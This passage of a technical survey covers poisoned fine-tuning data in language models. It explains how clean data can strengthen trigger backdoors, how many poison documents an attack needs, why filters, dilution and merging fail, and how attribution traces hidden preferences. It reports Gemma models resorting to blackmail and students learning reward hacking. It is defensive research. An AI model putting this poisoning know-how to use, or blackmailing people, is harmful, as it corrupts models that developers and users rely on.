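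The rise from 6.7% to 15.7% is much smaller than in the other experiments. The researchers reported each run at its worst point in training, but this does not explain the rise, because students trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% when scored the same way.

### Why clean data can strengthen the poison

In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the student could connect German with either one. Clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which makes the name the better explanation.

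Clarke and colleagues express this as a ridge regression, a standard method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. Let x be the part of the German influence that the student attributes to the task, and y the part it attributes to the trigger. Poisoned examples contain both features and carry the full influence, set to 1, so a perfect fit needs x + y = 1. Clean examples contain only the task and carry no influence, so a perfect fit needs x = 0. Leaving out random noise, the student minimises

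n_p (1 − x − y)² + q n_c x² + a x² + c y².

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with exactly the same task. The last two terms represent the pull of the original model, where a is the penalty for using the task and c is the penalty for using the trigger. The researchers assume that c is much larger than a, because the task shapes the whole prompt and response, so a small adjustment to how the model treats it has a large effect. A single name is a weak feature and needs a much larger adjustment to have the same effect.

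At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to x and y are both zero, which gives

n_p (1 − x − y) = (a + q n_c) x = c y.

Solving for y gives

y = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)].

A question about the weather from Michael contains the trigger but no number list, so only y affects the answer.

Clarke and colleagues chose the constants a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these constants, 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean data, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so y = 1/31.3, or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises y to 1/1.315, or 0.76.

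| Training data | Attributed to the task (x) | Attributed to the trigger (y) | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0.958 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| The same, plus 100,000 matching clean lists | 0.011 | 0.760 | 0.228 |
| The same, plus 100,000 unrelated examples | 0.958 | 0.032 | 0.010 |

The student in the first row fits its training data almost perfectly, but nearly everything it has learned concerns number lists, so it chats normally. In the second row, connecting German with number lists would be wrong 100,000 times. The student pays the higher price and connects it with the name. (The values of y are shares of the influence, not percentages of German answers.)

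The formula also explains why poisoning requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. However much clean data the developer adds, y cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p). This limit is 0.21 for 400 poisoned examples and 0.77 for 5,000. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, the model never answered in German with 400 poisoned lists, but did so 18% of the time with 500.

Measurements inside the network support this account, though they cover only two students. Clarke and colleagues compared the students' activations with the shift that an instruction to speak German causes in the original model. When a student was trained only on poisoned lists, its activations moved slightly in that direction on all prompts, by 100 units when the prompt named Michael and 51 when it gave another name. When a student was trained on the mixture, its activations moved by 600 units for Michael and hardly at all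 for other names.

The researchers acknowledge that the account is incomplete. It implies that poisoned examples alone can never have much effect, but Gemma learned the backdoor without clean data once it had 50,000 or more poisoned lists. For a training set of fixed size, the formula also predicts a peak at 50% poison if the clean lists match perfectly. To get the observed peak near 30%, q would have to be about 0.18, which seems low for lists that came from the same prompt templates. The basic idea, that clean examples determine which feature gets the credit, also fits an experiment with handwritten digits, but the numbers are only illustrative.

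In the digit experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all marked with a white patch and labelled as 7, alongside correctly labelled images of other digits. The classifier then mistook 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 taught it to rely on the patch and raised this rate to 60.5%, while adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the rate to 6.2%.

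### Which clean data has this effect

The language-model experiments show much the same pattern. The rates below are for prompts with the trigger, using Qwen3-8B:

| Poisoned data | Clean data | Rate of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 German-teacher lists | 20,000 clean number lists | 33.6% |
| | half number lists, half general instructions | 10.4% or 28.4% |
| | 20,000 general instructions | 0% |
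| 200 archaic bird names | 4,800 modern names for the same birds | 60.1% |
| | 4,800 names of other modern birds | 41.0% |
| 194 reward-hacking examples | 776 ordinary answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| | 776 general instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
| | 776 mathematics word problems | 6.0% |

The two figures for the half-and-half mixture depend on who wrote the answers to the general instructions. In separate runs with bird names, general instructions produced almost no nineteenth-century answers. In the case of reward hacking, though, general instructions raised misalignment somewhat.

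This is a problem for a developer who buys data for the same skill from several vendors, because the honest vendors supply the kind of clean data that works best. A poisoned vendor's prompt template or usual subject can act as the trigger, as fish did in the recipe experiment. Clarke and colleagues point out that the same could happen when a developer trains one student model on the outputs of several specialised models, one of which has an unwanted trait.

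They suggest removing or standardising such source-specific features before mixing, though they did not test this on real sources. In their controls, when they deleted the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had been above 90%. A developer can rewrite a source's template in this way, but can't remove its subject matter without losing the data.

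### Poison spread over training stages

Mixing can also happen across training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, developers often train a model further on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with the better one labelled. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that place some poison in each stage.

When only the fine-tuning data was poisoned, clean preference training seemed to remove the backdoor. But poisoned preference data could bring it back. When preference training adjusted the model directly on the preference pairs, the poison in each stage added to the other's effect. When the pairs instead trained a separate reward model to score the language model's answers, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both worked on all but the smallest model tested.

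These results come mainly from a single attacker who used the same trigger in both stages. Attackers with different triggers helped each other much less. A developer who buys both kinds of data from one supplier should treat them as one source and repeat the tests after the last stage of training.

### An order of tests and its cost

Testing each source alone is still the best place to start, because mixing can also hide behaviour that a source teacher shows plainly. Clarke and colleagues trained students on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and 19–25% of the students' answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned. When they attached a trigger to those examples and added 30,000 general instructions, the rate on ordinary prompts fell to 3.3–5.4%, about the same as the original model's. With the trigger, the rate was 49–54%, so a developer who tested only the mixture, and without the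 trigger, would have missed the misalignment.

The developer should then train on the full mixture and repeat the questions, with and without each source's distinctive features. If one vendor's prompts all begin with a certain greeting or system prompt, the developer should add it before the unrelated questions. An exact match may not be necessary. In the reward-hacking experiment, the trained model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time when the system prompt only resembled the inoculation prompt, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

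If a model trained on the mixture shows a behaviour that no source teacher showed, the developer can retrain it with one source left out at a time. The behaviour should disappear when the responsible source is left out. Suppose one vendor supplied the 5,000 poisoned lists and four others supplied 25,000 clean lists each. By the regression formula, leaving out one clean vendor changes y only from 0.760 to 0.758, while leaving out the vendor that supplied the poisoned lists removes the effect entirely.

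This comparison can fail in two cases. With only two sources, leaving one out is the same as testing the other alone, and the behaviour disappears whichever one is removed, so an honest vendor could be blamed. If two vendors teach the same backdoor, removing one vendor's data leaves the backdoor in place. Hayes and Ohrimenko had already found that retraining without one party's data was not a sufficient defence for simpler models.

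For m sources, the full programme takes m runs on single sources, one on the mixture and m with one source left out, or 2m + 1 in total. The runs differ in length, so it is more informative to count the data. Call the cost of training once on the full mixture C. The single-source runs together cost C, because each example appears in one of them. In the leave-one-out runs each example appears m − 1 times, so they cost (m − 1)C. The total is

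C + C + (m − 1)C = (m + 1)C.

| Sources | Single-source runs | Full mixture | Leave-one-out runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 runs, C | 1 run, C | 4 runs, 3C | 9 runs, 5C |
| 10 | 10 runs, C | 1 run, C | 10 runs, 9C | 21 runs, 11C |

The leave-one-out runs use most of the compute, so it makes sense to save them for mixtures that have shown a problem. Without them, the tests use 2C of compute however many sources there are. Testing every combination is rarely realistic, since ten sources can be combined in 1,023 ways.

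Researchers have looked for substitutes that need less compute than training a model on every combination of data. Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, trained one model per part of a text collection and averaged the models' weights to imitate training on a combination. The averaged models gave quite good estimates of how accurately a model trained on the combined data would predict new text. *Merge to Mix* (2025) uses the same method to choose among mixtures of fine-tuning data. A developer could imitate all the leave-one-out runs by averaging the source teachers' weights, without training more models.

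Averaging separately trained models is a risky shortcut for finding backdoors, though. In the German experiment, a model trained on only the poisoned lists and one trained on only the clean lists both answer Michael in English. The backdoor forms when one model has to fit both sets at once, so averaging the two separate models would probably miss it.

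## Filtering examples before training

A developer who suspects a source of teaching something unwanted may be able to remove the responsible examples and keep the rest of the file. A filter scores each example and discards those above some threshold. Building one requires either a signature, meaning a feature of the text that separates bad examples from good ones, or a description of the unwanted behaviour that a reader could check for. Narang and colleagues see this requirement as the weak point of filtering, because a developer with a contaminated dataset may have neither.

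### Fixed wording

The simplest filter searches for a text pattern. In the Eagle dataset, a one-line search for answers that begin with "Eagle:" finds all 1,000 examples. Discarding them would empty the file, so the developer should delete only the prefix from each answer and keep the joke. Answers that use a refusal template should be discarded whole, since little remains of them without the template.

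A pattern works only if someone has noticed the wording, but comparing word frequencies can find wording that nobody has noticed. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that divides each word's count in the suspect dataset by its count in a reference dataset and uses the ratios to flag examples. If "Eagle:" occurs 1,000 times in one vendor's file and twice in a reference file of the same size, its ratio is 500, while the ratio for "because" should be near 1. The filter flagged every poisoned example and no others in a public backdoor dataset whose trigger is the made-up word "BadMagick". A developer with several sources could use the other vendors' files as the reference.

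Filtering by word frequency fails when the poisoned examples use ordinary words. Earlier researchers had built one of the test datasets, which was about Israeli dishes, to change a model's behaviour on other subjects. The filter caught none of it, even when its reference was clean data of the same kind.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also act as a judge, reading the examples and deciding which to discard. When Draganov and colleagues told a judge how the Israeli-dishes dataset worked, it caught every poisoned example without flagging a clean one. They also tried a judge that was told nothing about the attack. It read 1,000 examples, listed themes that seemed suspicious, and flagged any examples that matched them. This judge caught every BadMagick example, but it also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset.

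A judge model is well suited to finding bad medical advice in training examples, if someone thinks to have it check medical advice. Narang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score the source teachers' answers, and it could score the training examples in the same way.

The bad answers that a judge misses still matter. If a judge caught 90% of the 7,049 bad answers in a harmful source, about 705 would remain. They would still make up about 16% of the training examples, counting repeats. In the recipe experiment, a 20% share of dangerous answers was enough to make a model misaligned in some contexts.

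Filtering by purpose avoids this problem. If the developer bought the data to teach intent classification, the medical answers have no use, and the developer can discard them all without any medical knowledge. The same rule would remove the number lists from the sources with hidden animal preferences, because only the other examples teach the joke. Filtering by purpose doesn't help when the same answer teaches both the skill and the unwanted behaviour, as the Eagle answers do.

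### How many good examples a filter discards

Recall is the share of bad examples that a filter catches. Precision is the share of discarded examples that really were bad. Let p be the share of the data that is poisoned, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of good examples that the filter wrongly flags. Then

precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p) f].

When only a small share of the examples is poisoned, a judge can easily discard many more good examples than poisoned ones. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 examples are poisoned. A judge that catches all of them and wrongly flags 7.8% of the other 99,000 discards 7,722 good examples, so only about one in nine of the examples it discards is poisoned.

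| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Poisoned examples caught | Good examples discarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 100% | 7.8% | 1,000 | 7,722 | 11.5% |
| Word frequency | 100% | 3.6% | 1,000 | 3,564 | 21.9% |
| Stricter threshold | 80% | 1% | 800 | 990 | 44.7% |
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

For the judge and the word-frequency filter, the recall figures are Draganov and colleagues' results on BadMagick, and the false-positive rates are their results on clean data. These rates therefore assume a trigger as conspicuous as BadMagick's. The other two rows are hypothetical. A filter with full recall would need a false-positive rate of about 1% to reach even 50% precision.

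When a filter wrongly removes 8% of the good data, the losses are not random and can fall mainly on one subject or one supplier. This can do more harm than losing 8% at random, which most developers could probably tolerate.

### Clusters and outliers

Some filters remove examples that are unlike the rest. They convert each example into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then discard small separate clusters or isolated points. This can work if the poisoned examples are a minority and resemble one another more than they resemble the good ones. If a source has corrupted all of its examples, none of them stands out within its file, and the developer has to compare the file with those from other sources.

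Honest sources can also look unusual in such a comparison. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for captioned images that relies partly on relationships among examples. It removed 5–10% of the examples when given clean data from one source at a time, but 20% when given a clean mixture of three equal parts, one from a collection called CC3M and two from another called COCO. Within the mixture, it removed 41.4% of the CC3M examples but only 5.7% of those in one of the COCO parts. CC3M made up a third of the mixture but more than two-thirds of the discarded examples. The filter may have removed more of CC3M simply because it differed from the rest. The same could happen with text when a developer combines data from one unusual vendor with data from several similar ones.

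### When deleting examples does not remove the trait

Number lists from a biased teacher are a much harder case, because they still carried the trait after filtering and manual inspection. Cloud and colleagues suggest that filtering may be insufficient even in principle, since the signal seems to lie in statistical patterns and not in the meaning of the text. Draganov and colleagues found that none of eleven data-level defences worked consistently against a dataset with a covert sentiment.

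Filters can also fail on ordinary, unpoisoned instruction data. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen base model on answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B to 20,000 typical instruction-tuning prompts. Gemma often produces despairing answers when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. The teacher and student came from different model families, so subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for any transfer.

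After a judge removed 1,011 answers that showed any negative emotion, a student trained on the remaining answers still scored 0.68 on a ten-point scale of negative emotion, clearly above a student trained on a Llama model's answers. Removing all 1,988 answers that any of several judge passes had flagged lowered the score only to 0.63, which is within the variation between training runs. Both scores are low and mostly reflect mild remarks.

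In another test, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model that denies many documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. A classifier flagged only four of its 20,000 answers as politically sensitive in China. A Llama student trained on the remaining answers denied about 35% of the documented facts in a set of test questions, up from about 1% before training.

Replacing answers worked better than deleting them. Gemma 4 31B resorts to blackmail nearly every time in a contrived office scenario. When Conmy trained an Nvidia model on Gemma's answers to ordinary prompts, the Nvidia model's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26%. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from a Qwen chat model cut it to 8.7%. Similarly, adding 660 questions about China with honest answers reduced the Llama student's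 denials to about 5%.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) had already reported this pattern with Google's Gemini. For both blackmail and confusion about the current date, there were small sets of prompts where replacing the answers with another model's removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. A plausible reason is that the student model still generalises from the remaining answers after a deletion, whereas a replacement trains it on different answers to the prompts that matter most.

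A developer could keep the prompts in a vendor's file and have another model write new answers. The developer would then lose the answers it paid the vendor for, and the other model may introduce unwanted behaviour of its own.

### Tracing a behaviour back to examples

To replace only a few answers, the developer has to know which ones teach the unwanted behaviour. Training-data attribution estimates how much each example contributes to a behaviour, whether or not its text looks suspicious. The standard tool, the influence function, approximates how removing an example would affect the model, without the developer having to retrain it.

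Let θ̂ be the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples, and let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on example z. If the developer gives z a small extra weight ε, the minimum moves to new weights θ_ε. The gradient of the total loss must be zero there, which to first order means

H(θ_ε − θ̂) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ̂) = 0,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving this gives θ_ε − θ̂ = −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂). Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. If B(θ) measures the unwanted behaviour, for example the log-probability of a harmful answer, then removing z changes it by about

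ΔB = (1/n) ∇B(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

Removing the examples with the most negative scores should reduce the behaviour most. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that removing one example changes the model little. Adding up the scores of many examples also ignores interactions between them, which can be large for poison that works only in a mixture. The computation is also heavy, because it requires a gradient for every example and H has as many rows as the model has weights.

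Influence functions have a mixed record on language models. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues) found the standard version ineffective at identifying the training records behind toxic output, and developed one that scores individual tokens. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually measure influence on a single test answer, which can favour training examples that resemble that answer in form rather than in meaning. It instead measures influence on a concept, such as "evil", that can be located inside the model.

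*Concept Influence* reports a method that separated aligned from misaligned examples better than standard influence functions in every domain tested. On insecure code, a model trained on the full dataset had an "evil" score of about 1%, while one trained only on the examples the method ranked highest scored around 10%, so the ranking had found examples that contributed to the behaviour. The paper also reports that approximate methods ran more than 20 times faster than gradient-based ones and did about as well when the training data and test questions covered similar subjects. That condition is a serious limitation for a developer worried about side effects on unrelated subjects.

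#### Finding a hidden theme and replacing a few answers

All these methods need a behaviour to trace, so they don't help a developer who doesn't know what is wrong. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) addresses this problem. It uses covert-sentiment data like that of Draganov and colleagues, in which ordinary answers carry a hidden liking for Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Each poisoned answer has a matching clean answer to the same prompt.

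The GradDiff method identified each dataset's theme without a prior description of it. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the work, reports that the method labelled the four datasets US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. A person who saw "devotional language" listed as the main difference between a vendor's answers and clean ones would know what to ask the trained model about.

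With the theme known, the researchers used several methods to choose 1% of the poisoned documents and replaced those with their clean twins. Barlark gives these results for how often the student then mentioned the target:

| How the researchers chose the 1% | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Language model as judge | 54% |
| MAGIC, an existing attribution method | 37% |
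| SwapMagic, their new method | 31% |

The random control matters because any replacement adds clean data, which the researchers acknowledge accounts for part of the benefit of swapping. At 1%, that part was small, since random replacement lowered the rate by two percentage points and SwapMagic lowered it by 32. After SwapMagic, the student still named the target in 31% of its answers. Replacing documents also generally worked better than dropping them, as in Conmy's experiments.

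The researchers describe the methods as expensive and slow to run, and say they may be difficult to apply to the largest models. They also call the task unrealistically favourable because it makes the effect of changing the data unusually easy to estimate. Their preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative. The work shows that attribution can trace a hidden preference to particular examples, but developers can't yet rely on it for purchased data.

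A vendor's file also comes without clean twins, so the developer would have to generate them with a trusted model. Keeping the original prompts would be important because a twin whose prompt contains a trigger teaches the model to behave normally when the trigger is present. Clean examples without the trigger can strengthen a backdoor, so Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, see a potential limitation in any method that filters a dataset in isolation.

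### Rejecting a whole source

The developer can also discard everything from one supplier, which avoids having to find the individual bad examples. This makes sense if the supplier has corrupted every example.

A filter that is too imprecise to judge single examples can still help identify the source of the poison. Suppose the 100,000 examples from the earlier calculation come from ten sources of equal size, and one source supplied all 1,000 poisoned examples. The judge wrongly flags about 780 of the 10,000 examples in each clean source. In the poisoned source it flags about 1,702, made up of the 1,000 poisoned examples and about 702 good ones. If the judge's errors are independent, a clean source's count would rarely differ from 780 by more than 80, so the poisoned source is easy to identify.

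However, real false-positive rates differ between sources. *TraceGuard* removed clean examples from one collection at seven times the rate of another, a larger gap than the one in this calculation. A high count is therefore a good reason to train and test a source teacher, but not enough to reject a supplier.

A developer loses little by rejecting a source when other sources teach the same skill. In the example of four vendors, vendor 4 taught unsafe medical advice and nothing about sorting customer requests. Without it, three vendors still teach sorting, and only one teaches the unsafe advice instead of two. But each of those three also teaches something unwanted, and rejecting them all would leave no vendor that teaches sorting. The Eagle and Topaz sources present the same difficulty. If the developer rejects the Topaz source, the model stops writing "Topaz:" but begins all of its answers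 with "Eagle:" instead of half of them.

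## Averaging the sources: pooled training, closeness penalties and weight merging

A developer who can't clean a source or do without it can keep all the sources and rely on the good ones to outweigh the bad. The simplest way is to train one model on all the data, perhaps with extra clean data added. If the developer has already trained a teacher model on each source, other options are to penalise the new model for departing from the teachers' predictions or to average the teachers' weights. All these methods weaken a behaviour that only one source teaches, but some of it can survive because they don't require the sources to agree on it.

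### Does clean data dilute a cost?

In pooled training, a behaviour that needs no trigger appears at a rate that roughly matches its source's share of the examples. Reducing a slogan from 10% of answers to 1% therefore means raising the ratio of clean to bad data from 9:1 to 99:1, which takes eleven times as much clean data. Narang and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which adding benign data reduced harmful behaviour without eliminating it.

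Backdoors are much harder to dilute, because the clean examples don't contain the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens per weight, and added 250 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although these documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

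The same was true in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had almost no effect on how often the trigger worked. Most of the added examples were ordinary instructions unrelated to harmful requests, so the result fits the regression account of mixed data, in which unrelated examples change nothing.

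Larger models don't seem to resist small amounts of poisoned data better either. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were harmful. In most model families, the larger models learned the harmful behaviour faster, though Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend. All the sets were the same size, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the number of harmful examples from the effect of their share of the set.

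*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports pretraining results that seem to contradict the idea of a near-constant number of poisoned documents. In one series of runs, a model with four billion weights was trained on 100 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on clean data to act as an agent. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the trigger produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 20.0% of test prompts. The rate was 0.8% with 0.01% poisoned text and 1.4% with 0.0005%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise.

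However, the total amount of text stayed the same in these runs, so cutting the share of poison also cut the number of poisoned documents. The smallest dose was 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, and it rarely produced a harmful command. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained a similar amount of text, about 420,000 tokens, and reliably produced gibberish. The command is probably harder to learn, and it also had to survive the later training. So 250 documents is not a general threshold, and developers don't know how many it would take to teach the behaviour an attacker might choose.

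Training on clean data after the poison does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. But Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor whose trigger occurs naturally in users' requests, and it still worked on 91–93% of prompts after each of three stages of clean training.

Mixing sources affects hidden preferences differently. Schrodi and colleagues mixed data from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher with the same preference, and found that this usually suppressed the transfer. This is probably because each model expresses the preference through its own choice of tokens. A Qwen student can pick up the preference from Qwen's choices, but Gemma's different choices interfere with that signal. Dilution is a less likely explanation because the second teacher's data was not clean.

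Adding more data from the same biased teacher has the opposite effect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that transfer grew as the data included more distinct number lists, but repeating a small set more often did not have the same effect. Clean lists from the student's own base model can also strengthen a preference tied to a trigger, as in the German experiment with prompts from Michael.

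| Study | Contamination | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Total text, from 12 to 260 billion tokens | Backdoor works at every size |
| Souly and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger | Clean examples, from 1,000 to 100,000 | Almost no change |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a trigger | Poisoned share, from 0.1% to 0.0005% | Success falls from 20.0% to 1.4% |
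| Schrodi and colleagues | Hidden preference | Added a teacher from another model family | Transfer mostly disappears |
| Narang and colleagues | Bad medical advice, no trigger | Bad sources, from three in four to one in four | Bad answers fall from 34 to 17 of 80 |

Most of the differences depend on whether the added data contradicts the bad data in the same contexts. In the medical experiment, every source answered the same 7,049 questions, so the model also saw sound answers to the questions that the bad source answered badly. With a backdoor, nothing in the clean data contradicts the bad behaviour when the trigger is present. A developer who wants to dilute a bad behaviour should therefore look for clean answers to the prompts that elicit it, which is possible only if the developer knows those prompts.

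### Penalties for departing from the source teachers

A developer with several source teachers could also train a student on the pooled data and penalise it for diverging from any of them, in the hope that the clean teachers will hold it back. At a given context, let s be the student's distribution over the next token and let p₁, …, p_m be the distributions of the m teachers. The loss is then

(loss on the pooled data) + λ Σᵢ KL(s ‖ pᵢ),

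where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence isn't symmetric, so a developer could also use KL(pᵢ ‖ s), which behaves differently. Narang and colleagues prove for two teachers that, on its own, one penalty leads to the geometric mean of their distributions and the other to the arithmetic mean. The proof for m teachers is no harder, as long as every teacher gives every token some probability.

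With the student first, writing out the penalty gives

Σᵢ KL(s ‖ pᵢ) = Σ_v s(v) [m log s(v) − Σᵢ log pᵢ(v)].

Let g(v) = [p₁(v) × … × p_m(v)]^(1/m) be the geometric mean for token v, so that Σᵢ log pᵢ(v) = m log g(v). The values of g don't generally add up to 1, so let Z be their sum and divide by it. Substituting log g(v) = log [g(v)/Z] + log Z gives

Σᵢ KL(s ‖ pᵢ) = m KL(s ‖ g/Z) − m log Z.

The last term does not depend on the student, and the first is zero only when s = g/Z, so the penalty is lowest at this rescaled geometric mean.

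With the teachers first, let p̄(v) be the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities. Then

Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ s) = Σᵢ Σ_v pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v) − m Σ_v p̄(v) log s(v).

Only the last term depends on the student. It is m times the student's cross-entropy loss on data distributed as p̄, so it is smallest when s = p̄. If the sources are equal in size and each teacher has matched its own data exactly, training on the pooled data already leads the student to p̄, so the penalty changes nothing.

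Suppose the base model gives a brand name a probability of 0.02 at some point in an answer. One of four sources promotes the brand, and its teacher gives the name 0.80. The other three teachers leave it at 0.02. The two means are

arithmetic: (0.80 + 3 × 0.02)/4 = 0.215

geometric: (0.80 × 0.02³)^(1/4) ≈ 0.050, before rescaling.

A geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, so Z is at most 1 and rescaling can't lower a token's geometric mean. If the first teacher took its extra probability from all the other tokens in proportion, the geometric means of those other tokens add up to (0.20 × 0.98³)^(1/4) ≈ 0.659. Adding the brand name's own geometric mean gives Z ≈ 0.709, and the brand name's probability after rescaling is 0.071.

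| | Four teachers | Ten teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Teacher that promotes the brand | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.215 | 0.098 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.033 |

With four teachers, the student would be about 3.5 times as likely as the base model to write the brand name under the geometric mean, or 11 times under the arithmetic mean, even though three of the teachers had learned nothing about it. During training the student also fits the pooled data, which moves its probability towards the arithmetic mean. A student trained with the geometric penalty would therefore write the name with a probability between 0.071 and 0.215.

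The geometric mean gives much better protection when the other teachers actively avoid a token. If the other three gave the brand name a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.02, the geometric mean before rescaling would fall to about 0.001, while the arithmetic mean would still be 0.20. But the geometric mean would also suppress a useful behaviour if one source had taught its teacher to avoid it.

#### Staying close to the original model

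The developer could instead penalise the student for moving away from the base model, a method that needs no source teachers. The evidence that this works is mixed. Feng and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who used such a penalty to train a model whose misalignment did not spread to other subjects. In their own experiments on hidden preferences, Feng and colleagues found the reverse.

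In one of these, the training data was a selection of existing preference pairs that a biased system prompt made the teacher favour more strongly. The students acquired no bias when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak, and they acquired more bias as the researchers strengthened the penalty. Penalties on the size of the weight changes had a similar effect on models trained on the number lists. A rank-256 adapter trained on 10,000 lists from a teacher that preferred cats barely acquired the preference without a penalty. With a well-tuned penalty, it acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 adapter, or more strongly.

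Limiting the rank made the most difference. After training on 25,800 of these lists, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one with a rank-1 adapter did so 87% of the time. The researchers hypothesise that such limits favour simple changes to the model, which express the preference more strongly. A general liking for cats may well be a simpler way to predict the teacher's digits than thousands of separate adjustments.

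These results also correct two findings by Nief and colleagues. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256, whereas Nief and colleagues had seen it rise and then fall. Full fine-tuning could also pass on the preference, which Nief and colleagues had concluded happened only with adapters, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter. Training every weight is therefore less of a safeguard than it first seemed, particularly for a developer who buys very large synthetic datasets.

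### Averaging the weights

Merging combines the source teachers directly, without further training. Let W₀ be one of the base model's weight matrices and Δᵢ the change that source i's adapter makes to it. The merged matrix is

W = W₀ + (1/m) Σᵢ Δᵢ.

Each Δᵢ is a product BᵢAᵢ of two thin matrices, and the developer has to average the products, not the thin matrices themselves. With two sources, averaging the A's and the B's separately and then multiplying gives

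¼ (B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂),

which includes two cross terms that neither source taught. Narang and colleagues avoided this by stacking four rank-16 adapters into one of rank 64, which stores the average exactly.

A linear approximation shows what merging should do to a model's behaviour. Let f(θ) be the model's logits, the scores that it turns into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. If the adapters change the weights only a little, each change has a roughly proportional effect on the logits, and the effects add up:

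f(θ₀ + (1/m) Σᵢ Δᵢ) ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ f(θ₀ + Δᵢ).

The merged model's logits are close to the average of the teachers' logits. Averaging the logits of m teachers means multiplying their probabilities and taking the m-th root, so merging should give roughly the rescaled geometric mean of those probabilities. Pooled training gives the arithmetic mean, so merging should be better at suppressing behaviour that few sources teach.

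Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, rely on a similar regularity in image models. When they average two models fine-tuned from the same starting point, the internal features of the result are close to the average of the two models' features. For a merged model a fraction α of the way from one model to the other, they bound the error by

½ α(1 − α) H ‖δ‖²,

where δ is the difference between the two models' weights and H is a limit on the curvature between them. If the models are twice as far apart, the possible error is four times as large. The approximation should therefore be least reliable for sources that have changed their teachers a great deal.

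#### Model soups and TIES merging

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes merging methods by how they transform each model's weight changes and how they then combine them. A model soup, introduced by Wortsman and colleagues in 2022, averages the changes without transforming them. According to *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), many studies have found that averaging several models fine-tuned for the same task improves accuracy on data both like and unlike the training data. Models trained on sources that all teach the same useful behaviour fit this description.

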